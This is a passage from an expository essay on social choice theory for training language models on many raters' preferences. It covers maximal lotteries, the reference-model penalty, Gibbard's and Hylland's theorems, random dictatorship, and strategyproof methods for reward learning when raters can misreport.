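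Some of the improvement may also come from GPT-4o, which in the main runs rated the answers, supplied model answers for the chatbots to learn from, and judged the final contest, in which it was also the opponent. Without GPT-4o's model answers, Llama's win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0% in a separate set of runs. Ordinary direct preference optimization also reached 37.0%, though on different data. Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and the usual correction for length may not work well for answers that long.

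Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, report that their method outperformed the RLHF and Nash-learning methods they compared it with on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also note that earlier methods with guarantees on performance during learning had to estimate an explicit preference model and solve the game exactly at each stage, while the simpler methods that scale to language models had no such guarantees. Their method partly closes this gap by making the model explore more. Nash-style training therefore works on real chatbots, but these experiments did not test whether a chatbot answers in the proportions of a maximal lottery when its raters' collective preferences form a cycle.

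### The pull of the reference model

Halpern and colleagues note that deployed versions of Nash learning keep the model close to a reference, as RLHF does. With two answers, we can work out the effect exactly. If a share s of raters prefers A to B, the equilibrium odds of A against B are

(reference odds of A against B) × exp((s − ½)/τ).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, the reference model gives A 10% of the time, and τ = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7, which raises A's probability to 23%. A maximal lottery would always give A, but the trained model gives B in more than three quarters of its replies. With τ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and A's probability is above 99.9%.

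The problem remains even when raters are unanimous. If they all prefer A to B but the reference model gives A only 0.1% of the time, then at τ = 0.1 the trained model gives A in 13% of its replies and B in 87%. Every rater prefers the policy that always gives A, so the output violates the Pareto condition.

Munos and colleagues have good reason to pull the model towards the reference policy. The preference model is likely to be most accurate on text similar to its training data, and the reference may be a policy known to be safe. The penalised method also keeps its guarantee on average utility when we compare it with policies equally close to the reference. But the guarantees that come from Arrow's conditions apply to the maximal lottery, and the penalty can move the model far from it.

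### Low-temperature sampling

A developer can also change the lottery after training by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. For one-word answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The lottery of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 then becomes about 6%, 6% and 89%. Its expected margin against B falls from zero to −6.7, so B beats it. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model answers C approaches 1, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer B to C.

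In a balanced cycle, a model sampled at a temperature near zero gives whichever answer training happened to leave slightly ahead, which is as arbitrary as the RLHF result in the colour experiment. Tsai and colleagues ran their evaluation at a temperature of 0.001, which removes almost all randomness. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would preserve the lottery over whole answers, but developers often lower the temperature for reasons unrelated to voting, such as avoiding the occasional odd word.

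### Near-duplicates and small shifts in opinion

Maximal lotteries handle exact clones well. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove that, given a few basic assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two requirements. First, adding clones of an answer must not change the probability of any answer outside the group of clones, and the clones must divide their group's probability as they would if no other answers existed. Second, if two separate electorates would both choose some lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. In the five-rater example, adding G lifted R past B under Bradley–Terry, but the maximal lottery gives B with or without G.

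Language models produce many clones that are only approximate, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding one can change the maximal lottery however closely it resembles an existing answer. Suppose raters prefer B to A by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always gives B. We then add A′, a light edit of A that raters prefer to both A and B by 50.1% to 49.9%. The lottery now always gives A′ instead. Because the votes are almost tied, either result is about equally acceptable to the majority, but the model's behaviour would still depend on which paraphrases happened to be available.

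Small changes among the raters can have equally abrupt effects. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of rater in which the equilibrium moves smoothly as the types' shares change, while the answer with the highest reward switches suddenly. But the equilibrium moves smoothly only while the cycle lasts. In the example with 100 raters, suppose four of the ten who rank the answers D, B, C, A swap the last two. C's margin over A shrinks to 2, and the lottery gives C 77% of the time, A 19% and B 4%. If two more raters make the same swap, A beats every other answer and the lottery always gives A. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates the same sensitivity with groups of users who speak different languages, and proposes lotteries that guard against the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

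For long answers, it may be unrealistic to expect a single majority winner or a precise lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of giving any answer in the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which each member beats every answer outside the group by majority. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this set might contain hundreds of good summaries, and any of them would be acceptable.

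Even this aim requires a preference model that stays consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. If it estimates that 60% of raters prefer A to B, it should also estimate that 40% prefer B to A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that several preference models in current use do not guarantee this consistency, without which the equilibrium may include answers outside the Smith set.

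### One user, one answer

If 51% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other answers, a maximal lottery gives A every time, so it does not represent opinions in proportion to their support. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the win rates into payoffs makes the equilibrium of the resulting game match the raters' preferences exactly.

Defenders can count this as an advantage, since users then rarely face randomness. Brandl and colleagues note that a maximal lottery mixes answers only when no option beats all the others by majority, and studies of political elections usually find a majority winner. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, such a winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. When maximal lotteries did mix, they mixed fewer than four options on average, with up to 30 available. It is uncertain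 whether these results carry over to language models. The simulations used a common political-science model in which voters and options have positions in a shared space, while the results on cycles in RLHF are based on independent rankings, under which majority winners become rare as the number of answers grows.

Brandl and colleagues admit that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They expect people to accept randomisation more readily when a group makes the same kind of decision often, such as where to have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many rounds the results even out, and each round is fair before the draw. They concede that a risk-averse voter who faces a decision only once might prefer a sure outcome.

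Language models fall between these cases. A model may answer the same question a million times, so the shares of A, B and C across all users will be close to the lottery's probabilities, but each user may ask only once. Of the 100 raters in the example, 45 consider C the best answer and 55 rank it third, and both groups would see it in two thirds of replies.

The best reply to these users is that any fixed answer would also lose to some alternative. If the model always gave A, 55 of the 100 raters would prefer C. If it always gave B, 70 would prefer A, and if it always gave C, 55 would prefer B. This is a reasonable defence when the raters disagree about style or taste. The defence is much weaker when some of them think an answer is dangerous, because the lottery ignores how strongly they object. It gives C in two thirds of replies whether the raters who rank it third find it slightly dull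 or fear it could kill someone.

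## Choosing one rater at random: Gibbard's theorem

Under maximal lotteries, a single rater can sometimes make an answer she thinks is dangerous less likely by misreporting her ranking. In the example with 100 raters, C became more likely when 20 raters moved A above B. If one of the 20 had kept reporting her old ranking, C's probability would have been 79.6% instead of 80%, and A's and B's would have been 10.2% each instead of 10%. She likes C less than A or B, so this lie helps her whatever her utilities are.

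Arrow's theorem is about combining preferences that we already know, so it does not address this problem. Allan Gibbard's theorems are about strategyproof rules, under which nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. Both kinds of theorem apply to rankings of three or more options and conclude in some form of dictatorship, but a method that escapes one does not necessarily escape the other. For example, adding utilities in a common unit escapes Arrow's theorem, but a rater could gain influence by reporting utilities ten times too large.

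Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the basic result, which covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and can produce at least three winners, one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

The Borda count is therefore open to misreporting. In the five-rater example, R beats B by 7 points to 6. Three of the raters rank the answers B, R, G. If one of them reports B, G, R instead, R drops to 6 points and her favourite, B, ties for first place.

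### Rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that turn rankings without ties into a lottery over the options. A ranking alone does not determine which of two lotteries a person prefers, so he assumed that people maximise expected utility. By his demanding standard, a rule is strategyproof only if no misreport can raise a person's expected utility, for any reports by the others and any utilities consistent with the person's true ranking.

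His theorem uses two simple types of rule:

- A unilateral rule depends on one fixed person's ranking and ignores everyone else's.
- A duple rule always chooses between the same two options, whatever people report.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Such a mixture is equivalent to drawing one of these rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and using it to choose the outcome.

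One of Gibbard's examples is to draw a ballot at random and choose the option at the top of it. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. We could also draw a pair of answers and a rater at random, and choose the answer the rater prefers. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its Borda count. A rater can sometimes gain by lying if we pick the answer with the highest Borda count, but never if we draw answers in proportion to their Borda counts, because her report then matters only when she is choosing between two answers.

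Rules that draw pairs can choose an answer that everyone ranks below another. If everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, the proportional Borda rule chooses A two thirds of the time and B one third, as Sprumont (2025) points out in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*. B wins whenever the draw leaves out A.

### Why efficiency leaves only random dictatorship

Gibbard's proof starts with a rater who swaps two adjacent answers in her ranking, moving B from just below A to just above it. Under a strategyproof rule, this swap can change only the probabilities of A and B. Otherwise, for some number k, the total probability of her top k answers would change even though her top k still contained the same answers. Someone who valued those answers at almost 1 and all others at almost 0 would then gain by submitting whichever of the two rankings gave the higher total,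 even if it was false.

Gibbard next shows that the probability shifted from A to B is the sum of two terms. The first depends only on this rater's own ranking and produces the unilateral rules in the mixture. The second depends only on how everyone ranks A against B and produces the duple rules. This restriction resembles Arrow's independence, but Gibbard derives it from strategyproofness instead of assuming it.

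Now suppose the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never chooses an option if everyone prefers some other option. With three or more options, this excludes duple rules, because everyone might prefer a third option to both members of the pair. A unilateral rule must always choose its one person's favourite. If everyone shared that person's ranking, any other choice would be inefficient, and because the rule ignores everyone else, it must give the same result whatever their rankings are.

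The only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random with fixed probabilities and chooses that person's favourite option. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. Efficiency can be weakened to unanimity, which requires the rule to choose an option for certain if everyone puts it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) states the theorem in this form and extends it to rules that return lotteries over sets of options.

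Gibbard's theorem does not cover rankings with ties, which raters might want to use for two paraphrases of the same answer. A rule that lets one person choose and a second person break the first one's ties is strategyproof, but it is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard notes that any strategyproof rule must still act like one of his mixtures whenever nobody reports a tie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of uniform random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, where efficiency here compares whole lotteries.

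### Reporting intensities does not help

Gibbard's rules receive only rankings. Hylland proved in 1980, in an unpublished paper separate from his work on aggregation, that rules that also receive preference intensities can do no better. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof, and Shasikanta Nandeibam found another at about the same time.

The theorem assumes a finite set of at least three options. Each person has a single favourite but may be indifferent between other options, and each compares lotteries by expected utility. People report utilities scaled from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and the rule must handle every combination of such utilities. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a rule therefore uses only each person's favourite from the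 reports.

A rule that uses intensities to find compromises can go wrong with just two raters and three answers. Suppose that when the raters have different favourites and both value the remaining answer above 0.5, the rule chooses that answer. Otherwise it tosses a coin between their favourites. If rater 1 ranks the answers A, C, B, rater 2 ranks them B, C, A, and both value C at 0.9, the rule picks C, which is a sensible compromise.

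But suppose rater 1's true ranking is C, A, B. If she reports it, the rule picks C or B with equal probability, because rater 2 gives A a utility of 0, and her expected utility is 0.5. If she instead pretends that A is her favourite and that C is worth 0.9 to her, C looks like a compromise and the rule picks it for certain, which raises her utility to 1.

Dutta and colleagues' proof relies on raters who are nearly indifferent between two answers. Because the rule is unanimous, either of two raters can guarantee that the other's favourite is chosen by naming it as her own. If rater 2 values rater 1's favourite almost as highly as her own, an honest report must give her nearly as much utility as that lie would. This leaves almost no probability for any third answer. Further steps show that each rater's share of the probability is fixed and that the same holds for all other utilities.

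The result changes if people cannot be nearly indifferent. Dutta and colleagues construct a strategyproof rule for two people choosing among three options, where each person's true utilities come only in fixed steps. When both people value the middle option at 0.5 or more, the rule can sometimes choose it. The probability of that choice can be as high as 20% with steps of 1/4, but is below 1% with steps of 1/128. As the steps shrink to zero, any convergent sequence of strategyproof and unanimous rules approaches a random dictatorship. Giving raters a five-point scale would not create this exception, because the steps must exist in their actual preferences, not just in their reports.

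A common unit of utility would not help either, because multiplying a rater's utilities by ten does not change which lotteries she prefers. If reporting the larger utilities got her a better lottery, she would report them whether or not they were true.

### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship with a uniform draw treats all raters equally and represents groups in proportion to their size. If 70% of raters put one answer first and 30% another, users see the answers in those proportions, whereas a maximal lottery would always give the majority's choice. If raters rank near-copies of an answer next to each other, the copies can divide that answer's share but cannot take any from other answers.

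A developer cannot work out these proportions from pooled win rates. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true in a second population where half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Random dictatorship chooses A or B with equal probability in the first population, but A or C in the second, so the developer has to ask raters for their favourites directly.

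The first of these populations also shows the main weakness of random dictatorship. Suppose every rater values her favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and her last choice at 0. Random dictatorship never chooses C, so the average utility is 0.5. Every rater would prefer always choosing C, which would raise the average to 0.9. A maximal lottery need not choose C either, because all three majority contests are tied and so any lottery is maximal.

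Gibbard proved that when there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule can avoid this kind of loss only by always choosing the same person's favourite. Any other strategyproof rule will sometimes return a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. Random dictatorship meets a weaker standard of efficiency because it never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another. Choosing A or B meets this standard because not everyone ranks C above A, and not everyone ranks C above B, even though everyone prefers C to the coin toss.

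The loss can be much larger. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but agree on the second-best option. Suppose each voter values her favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0. Random dictatorship then gives an average utility of 0.001, while the shared second choice would give 0.99. This matters for language models because people asked for the best possible essay would rarely name the same text. A developer could group similar essays before the draw, but the result would then depend on how the developer grouped them.

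Random dictatorship also gives extreme minorities more influence than many users would like. If one rater in 100 ranks a dangerous answer first, the model gives that answer in 1% of replies. The developer can exclude such answers beforehand, but not by counting raters' objections. If raters' reports determined which answers were available, the rule would no longer be a random dictatorship, and by Gibbard's theorem it would violate strategyproofness or unanimity.

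### Sharing power over a random ranking

Something close to random dictatorship also emerges when everyone is honest, if we keep more of Arrow's framework. Barberà and Sonnenschein (1978) and McLennan (1980) studied rules that return a lottery over complete group rankings. Their version of independence requires the probability that the group ranks A above B to depend only on individuals' preferences between A and B. Their Pareto condition requires this probability to be 1 if everyone prefers A to B. Drawing one person at random and adopting that person's entire ranking meets both conditions.

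A coalition's power is the probability that the group ranks A above B when every member of the coalition prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Under these conditions, a coalition has the same power over every pair. The following profile shows how the powers of two separate coalitions, S and T, are related.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of S | A, C, B |
| Members of T | B, A, C |
| Everyone else | C, B, A |

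Only S prefers A to B, only T prefers B to C, and only S and T prefer A to C. Any ranking that puts A above C must also put A above B or B above C, because otherwise it would put C above B and B above A. The probability that A ranks above C is therefore at most the sum of the other two probabilities, so S and T together have at most the sum of their separate powers.

Without chance, every power is 0 or 1. All the raters together have a power of 1 by the Pareto condition, so at least one rater must also have a power of 1, and that rater is Arrow's dictator. With chance, the power can be divided among many raters. Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, note that McLennan proved power is additive when there are at least six options, meaning that a coalition's power is exactly the sum of its members' powers. *A reexamination of additivity of power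 in randomized social preference* (2003) shows that power is also additive if two conditions in the spirit of Arrow's original ones replace the Pareto condition.

Similar results hold for rules that return a lottery over options instead of rankings. Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, consider rules that must choose from every possible set of options. They assume efficiency, a probabilistic form of independence, and regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. Under these assumptions, power is distributed almost exactly as in a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal weights.

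Maximal lotteries avoid this result by violating regularity. In the example with 100 raters, the lottery over A, C and D always selects C, but adding B raises A's probability from zero to 1/6. Nandeibam (2002) proved a related theorem for rules that take utilities as input. Under regularity, independence and two further conditions, these rules again distribute power according to a weak form of random dictatorship, so using preference intensities does not easily avoid the problem either.

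Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem bears most directly on proposals that use choice probabilities. In their model, each individual's choices are random and satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity, and the group's choices must do the same. The group's probability of choosing A over B may depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that pair. If every individual picks A with probability at least t, the group must too. They prove that, with three or more options, the group must copy one individual's choice probabilities exactly.

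Averaging the raters' log-odds and converting the result back into a probability meets all these conditions without a dictator, as long as every rater follows Bradley–Terry and has some chance of picking either answer. This is consistent with the theorem because Pattanaik and Barrett's proof depends on also allowing individuals who always make the same choice. Averaging log-odds can fail for such raters, and the theorem shows that no special treatment of them can extend the rule to include them while keeping all the conditions.

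### Is Gibbard's theorem good or bad news?

Gibbard considered any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, say that his theorem shattered early hopes for randomised rules, and criticise random dictatorship for its large variance and its failure to find good compromises. Brandl and colleagues instead call the theorem "much more positive" than the deterministic one. A uniform draw gives everyone an equal share of the power that a fixed dictator would hold alone, and versions of random dictatorship are used to assign objects fairly.

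Both readings are partly right, because choosing the dictator at random removes the unfairness of having a fixed one but does not help the rule find a compromise. An equal draw may be quite acceptable for a prompt with a few distinct answers and no good middle option, but it can waste most of the available utility when a long answer could satisfy nearly everyone. Random dictatorship also uses chance far more often than maximal lotteries do, since any disagreement about the best answer makes its outcome random.

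Gibbard's theorem is restrictive largely because it defines strategyproofness strictly, forbidding any lie that would help a rater under even one utility function consistent with their true ranking. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard that forbids only lies that would help under every such function. Many more rules meet this standard, including one that raises each answer's number of first places to some power and picks an answer with probability proportional to the result. If three answers have 50, 30 and 20 first places, the fourth power gives them probabilities of about 87%, 11% and 2%. A similar rule uses the number of majority contests each answer wins, so it can favour a compromise that few people put first.

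Maximal lotteries fail even this weaker standard, because in the example with 100 raters, lying about A and B helps the rater whatever their utilities are.

We could also require strategyproofness only for utilities that we consider likely. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, shows that this helps when people strongly prefer their favourite to everything else. For example, a rule can choose an answer whenever all raters but one put it first, and use random dictatorship otherwise. No rater gains by lying if she values her second choice at 0.5 or less, on a scale from 0 for her worst answer to 1 for her best.

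The restriction helps much less when raters value a compromise, their second choice, almost as much as their first. If the likely utilities include 1, 0.9 and 0 for the top three answers, Lederer's bound implies that no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee a probability above about 82% to an answer that 60% of raters put first. Lederer also proves that, with four or more options, a rule that always picks the majority winner when there is one cannot be strategyproof for any reasonably symmetric set of utilities, even if each ranking comes with only one possible utility function.

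Majority rule does better if cycles are impossible. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) considers an odd number of voters whose rankings always produce a majority winner. Choosing that winner is then strategyproof, and so is any fixed mixture of this rule with dictatorships. This guarantee holds only if the reported rankings also always have a majority winner, so a developer can't rely on it if a rater could create a cycle by lying.

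Raters usually do not know what other raters will report. McLennan (2007) models this by assuming that each voter regards the others' preferences as independent draws from some distribution. Even if a rule only has to rule out lies that benefit the liar on average under such beliefs, random dictatorship remains the only possibility for three or more options, given further conditions such as efficiency. Neither this standard nor Gibbard's depends on how much a liar gains. In the example with 100 raters, one lie lowers C's probability by only 0.4 percentage points, but if all 20 raters lied, it would fall from 80% to 67%.

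## Reward learning when raters can misreport

Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems apply to people who submit rankings or utilities. A rater in RLHF usually compares pairs of answers, and the developer infers her preferences from her choices. She can still misreport by choosing as someone with different preferences would. If she imitates that person well, the developer cannot detect the misreporting by collecting more of her choices, because an honest rater with those preferences would produce the same data.

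### Exaggeration

Suppose rater 1 prefers answer A to B by 2 units of utility, while raters 2 and 3 prefer B by 3 units and 1 unit. If all three report truthfully and the developer adds up their reports, B wins by 4 to 2. If rater 1 instead reports 20 units, A wins by 20 to 4.

A developer can remove this temptation by counting only which answer each rater prefers. B then wins by two votes to one, however strongly rater 1 claims to prefer A. But suppose B contains dangerous advice, and rater 1 really prefers A by 20 units. Her honest report is identical to the earlier lie, so a rule that relies only on reports must treat the two cases alike. Counting votes picks B in both cases, which in the second leaves the raters 16 units worse off in total than A would.

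Ordinary pooled RLHF limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating but does not remove the incentive. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers at the rates its fitted Bradley–Terry scores predict, on the same mix of prompts that raters saw in training. They prove that a rater always does better by exaggerating her preference further, so no report is ever the best one. In the example, honest choices give A a pooled win rate of 40%. If rater 1 chooses as though her gap were 20, she picks A almost every time instead of 88% of the time, and the win rate rises to 44%. She can't raise it further because she supplies only a third of the labels. Methods that fit a separate scale to each rater and then add the scales have no such cap.

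### Invented dislikes

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that keep raters separate. In their model, each of k raters has a weight for each feature of the text, and her reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Her choices follow Bradley–Terry, but she may base them on false weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward under the raters' true weights.

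They show that raters can manipulate existing methods with lies more subtle than exaggeration. In one example, rater 1 cares only about the first of two features, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and chooses as if her weights were (1, −1).

| Answer | Features | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward | Rater 1's pretended reward |
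|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| b | (¾, 0) | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, a has the higher total, 1 against ¾. After rater 1's lie, b appears to have the higher total, ¾ against ½, so the developer trains the model to give b. This raises rater 1's true reward from ½ to ¾ and leaves rater 2 with nothing. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the output that is best for the worst-off rater. If rater 2's weights are (½, ½) and both raters are honest, that method picks a, which gives each of them ½. If rater 1 instead reports that a is worth 0 to her, she appears to be the worst-off rater under a, and the method picks b.

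A single rater can make the outcome much worse for everyone else by misreporting. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on feature 1, an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on feature 2, and nobody cares about feature 3. Answer a has 0.9999 units of feature 1. Answer b has 0.01 units of feature 2 and 0.99995 units of feature 3. The true totals are 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b. But if the eleventh rater pretends to care only about feature 3, with a weight of 1, the reported total for b becomes 0.99995 and b wins. She gains 0.01, and total welfare falls by 99%. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

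This example depends on how the developer sets the raters' scales. The eleventh rater stays within the range of weights that the method allows, but the other ten use only a tenth of it. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, the ten would outvote her by about ten to one. Rescaling would not prevent the lie in the table, because rater 1 gains by changing the direction of her weights. Weights of (0.71, −0.71) have the same length as (1, 0) and still make b win.

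### Why honest reports can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best policy's welfare, where k is the number of raters.

From any election with k voters, the proof builds a training problem with a single prompt and one answer per candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so that raters' weights can express any utilities. Each voter becomes a rater who gets a reward of 1 from her favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from her second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. The answer that training produces is the winner of the election. If no rater can gain by lying during training, no voter can gain by lying in this election.

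By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a method uses no randomness, gives raters no reason to misreport and allows three or more options to win, one rater is a dictator. Suppose all the other raters put her favourite last and her second choice first. Her favourite wins with a total reward of about 1, although her second choice would give almost k. If only two options can ever win, the raters might all rank two other options first and second, and the total reward is then close to zero.

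The proof for randomised methods uses Gibbard's mixtures of rules that follow one person and rules that choose between two fixed options. The bad case resembles the earlier example of 1,000 voters with different favourites and a shared second choice. Following one rater gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k. If many answers could be the shared second choice, a rule that chooses between two fixed answers will rarely include it.

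This second half has a small gap, because Gibbard's theorem assumes that no voter can gain by lying under any utility function that fits her ranking, but the construction gives each ranking only one utility function. Hylland's theorem, which covers reported utilities, closes the gap for any method that respects unanimous favourites. If rewards are never negative, the bound can't be worse than 1/k. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn rater gives each rater a 1/k chance of getting her favourite, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the best possible.

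### The median rater on each feature

To do better than this worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). It has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward to each rater's own comparisons, which gives an estimated weight for every feature.
2. Draw a region around each rater's estimate that very probably contains the weights behind her choices. The region shrinks as she makes more comparisons.
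3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Do this for every combination of points in the raters' regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Medians resist exaggeration. Suppose five raters put weights of −3, −1, 2, 4 and 5 on the length of an answer. The mean is 1.4 and the median is 2, so either would make answers longer. If the first rater claims −300, the mean falls to −58 and answers become shorter, but the median stays at 2. She can move the median only by reporting a weight above 2, which would raise it further from her true weight of −3.

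For this to work with many features at once, the developer must be able to adjust each one without affecting the others. Formally, the combinations of average feature values that policies can achieve must form a box (a hyperrectangle). The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median, and lowers every feature with a negative median, as far as possible. Only the signs of the medians matter, so with an odd number of raters and perfect estimates, the method takes a majority vote on each feature. The vote ignores how strongly raters feel, so Rater 1's preference for avoiding dangerous advice counts no more than another rater's mild preference for bullet points.

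The box assumption is strong, since an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. It also excludes the example behind the k-times theorem, in which every answer has its own feature, so raising one answer's probability lowers another's. The median method therefore avoids the worst case because its assumption rules that case out.

With perfect knowledge of the weights that raters report, honesty is a rater's best strategy. With n comparisons per rater and d features, she can gain at most a constant times

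κ · √((d + ln(k/δ))/n)

by lying, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor κ is large when her comparisons tell the developer little about some policy that training might produce. Some incentive remains because an estimation error can flip the sign of a weight that is close to zero. A rater can guard against this by exaggerating the weight, which does not weaken the guarantee on average welfare.

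That guarantee bounds the loss in average reward by a sum of two terms. The second grows with k and shrinks with √n, so to keep it constant when going from 10 raters to 100, the developer would need 100 times as many comparisons from each rater. The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean of the raters' weights. The proof treats these weights as random draws and argues that the difference shrinks as the number of raters grows, which is true when the weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. If 80% of raters put a weight of 1 on a feature and 20% put a weight of −6 on it, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.4, however many raters there are. In that case, more data would make the method more likely to choose the direction with lower average welfare.

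### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules are strategyproof when raters report their weights, leaving estimation aside. They describe a trained model by its effect on people, which they represent as an impact vector. Each query offers two answers, and α is the first answer's features minus the second's. If the model picks the first answer with probability p, the query contributes α · (p − ½), and the impact vector is the average of these contributions over all queries.

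For example, suppose the first answer has two more units of detail than the second and one less unit of warmth, so α = (2, −1). If a model picks the first answer 75% of the time, this query contributes (0.5, −0.25) to its impact vector. A rater with weights of 1 on both features gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 compared with a coin toss. A rater who dislikes detail, with weights (−1, 1), loses 0.75. In general, a rater's welfare is the sum of the impact vector's entries, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every rater.

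The strategyproof rule reduces each rater's weights to a vote for one of the two answers to each query. A fixed function then turns the votes on a query into a probability for each answer. The function must never lower an answer's probability when that answer gains a vote, and it must follow unanimous votes. Majority rule meets both conditions, as does setting each answer's probability equal to its share of the vote.

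A rater then does best by reporting honestly. Her welfare is an average of separate terms, one per query, and her vote on a query affects only that query's term. Voting for the answer she prefers can raise that term but never lower it. Honest weights produce that vote on every query, so they maximise all the terms at once. Reporting weights ten times larger changes nothing, because each vote depends only on the sign of a weighted sum.

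### The restriction that makes room for majority rule

Majority rule on each query has no dictator, not even one chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the classical theorems need a wider range of preferences than linear rewards allow. But linearity alone is not enough to escape them, since the k-times theorem also assumes linear rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model differs in that all choices are two-way and a rater's welfare adds up across them.

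Majority voting in each context can reward misreporting when a rater's values do not add up across contexts. Suppose rater 1 wants a model to use the same tone in two contexts. She values formal answers in both at 1, informal answers in both at 0.9 and a mixture at 0, which no sum of separate values for each context can represent. Rater 2 votes for formal answers in the first context and informal ones in the second, and rater 3 votes for informal answers in both. If rater 1 votes honestly for formal answers in both, majority rule produces a mixture, which she values at 0. If she instead votes for informal answers in the first context, the model is informal in both and she gets 0.9.

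The other condition, that each choice has only two options, matters just as much. If a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own feature, linear rewards can represent any preference among lotteries over them, and Hylland's theorem applies again. Language models choose among very many answers to each prompt, so assuming two options is a simplification. It would fit a system that generates two candidate answers and picks one.

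The box assumption in the median method imposes a similar structure, except that raters vote on features the developer can set independently instead of on independent pairs of answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof rules in general terms. Under any such rule, the other raters' reports determine a menu of possible impacts for each rater, and she gets her favourite from that menu. Because the developer deploys one model for everybody, the raters' favourites must coincide, and menus that ensure this are difficult to find. Listing all the rules that achieve this is a long-standing open problem, even for ordinary lotteries over a few options.

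### Random dictatorship in a single model

Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the vote has the same effect as a random dictatorship. Implementing a random dictatorship literally would require training a separate model for each rater and drawing one at random for each user. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace all of these models.

The first step is to compute the impact of each rater's ideal model and average these impacts. Every impact strictly inside the set of achievable impacts corresponds to exactly one choice of parameters, if we ignore parameters that make no difference to any query. So if the average lies strictly inside the set, a developer can solve for the parameters that produce it. If it lies on the edge, for example because all raters agree on every query, the developer can get as close to it as desired by using larger and larger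 parameters.

With one query and three raters, two of whom prefer B, the single model gives A log-odds of −ln 2, about −0.69, so it picks A a third of the time. With more queries than features, the model may not match the vote shares on each query, but it gives every rater the same average welfare as the random draw.

Ordinary RLHF can produce the same result without being designed to. If raters always pick the answer they prefer and each supplies the same share of labels on every query, the pooled fit acts as a random dictatorship and is strategyproof. The examples of lying above relied on different conditions. Raters can gain by exaggerating under pooled RLHF when they would honestly pick the answer they like less some of the time, because they can choose more consistently than that. Raters who always pick their preferred answer cannot. Inventing dislikes helped raters when the method looked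 for the policy with the highest reward, whereas this result assumes that the trained model keeps choosing at the fitted rates.

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

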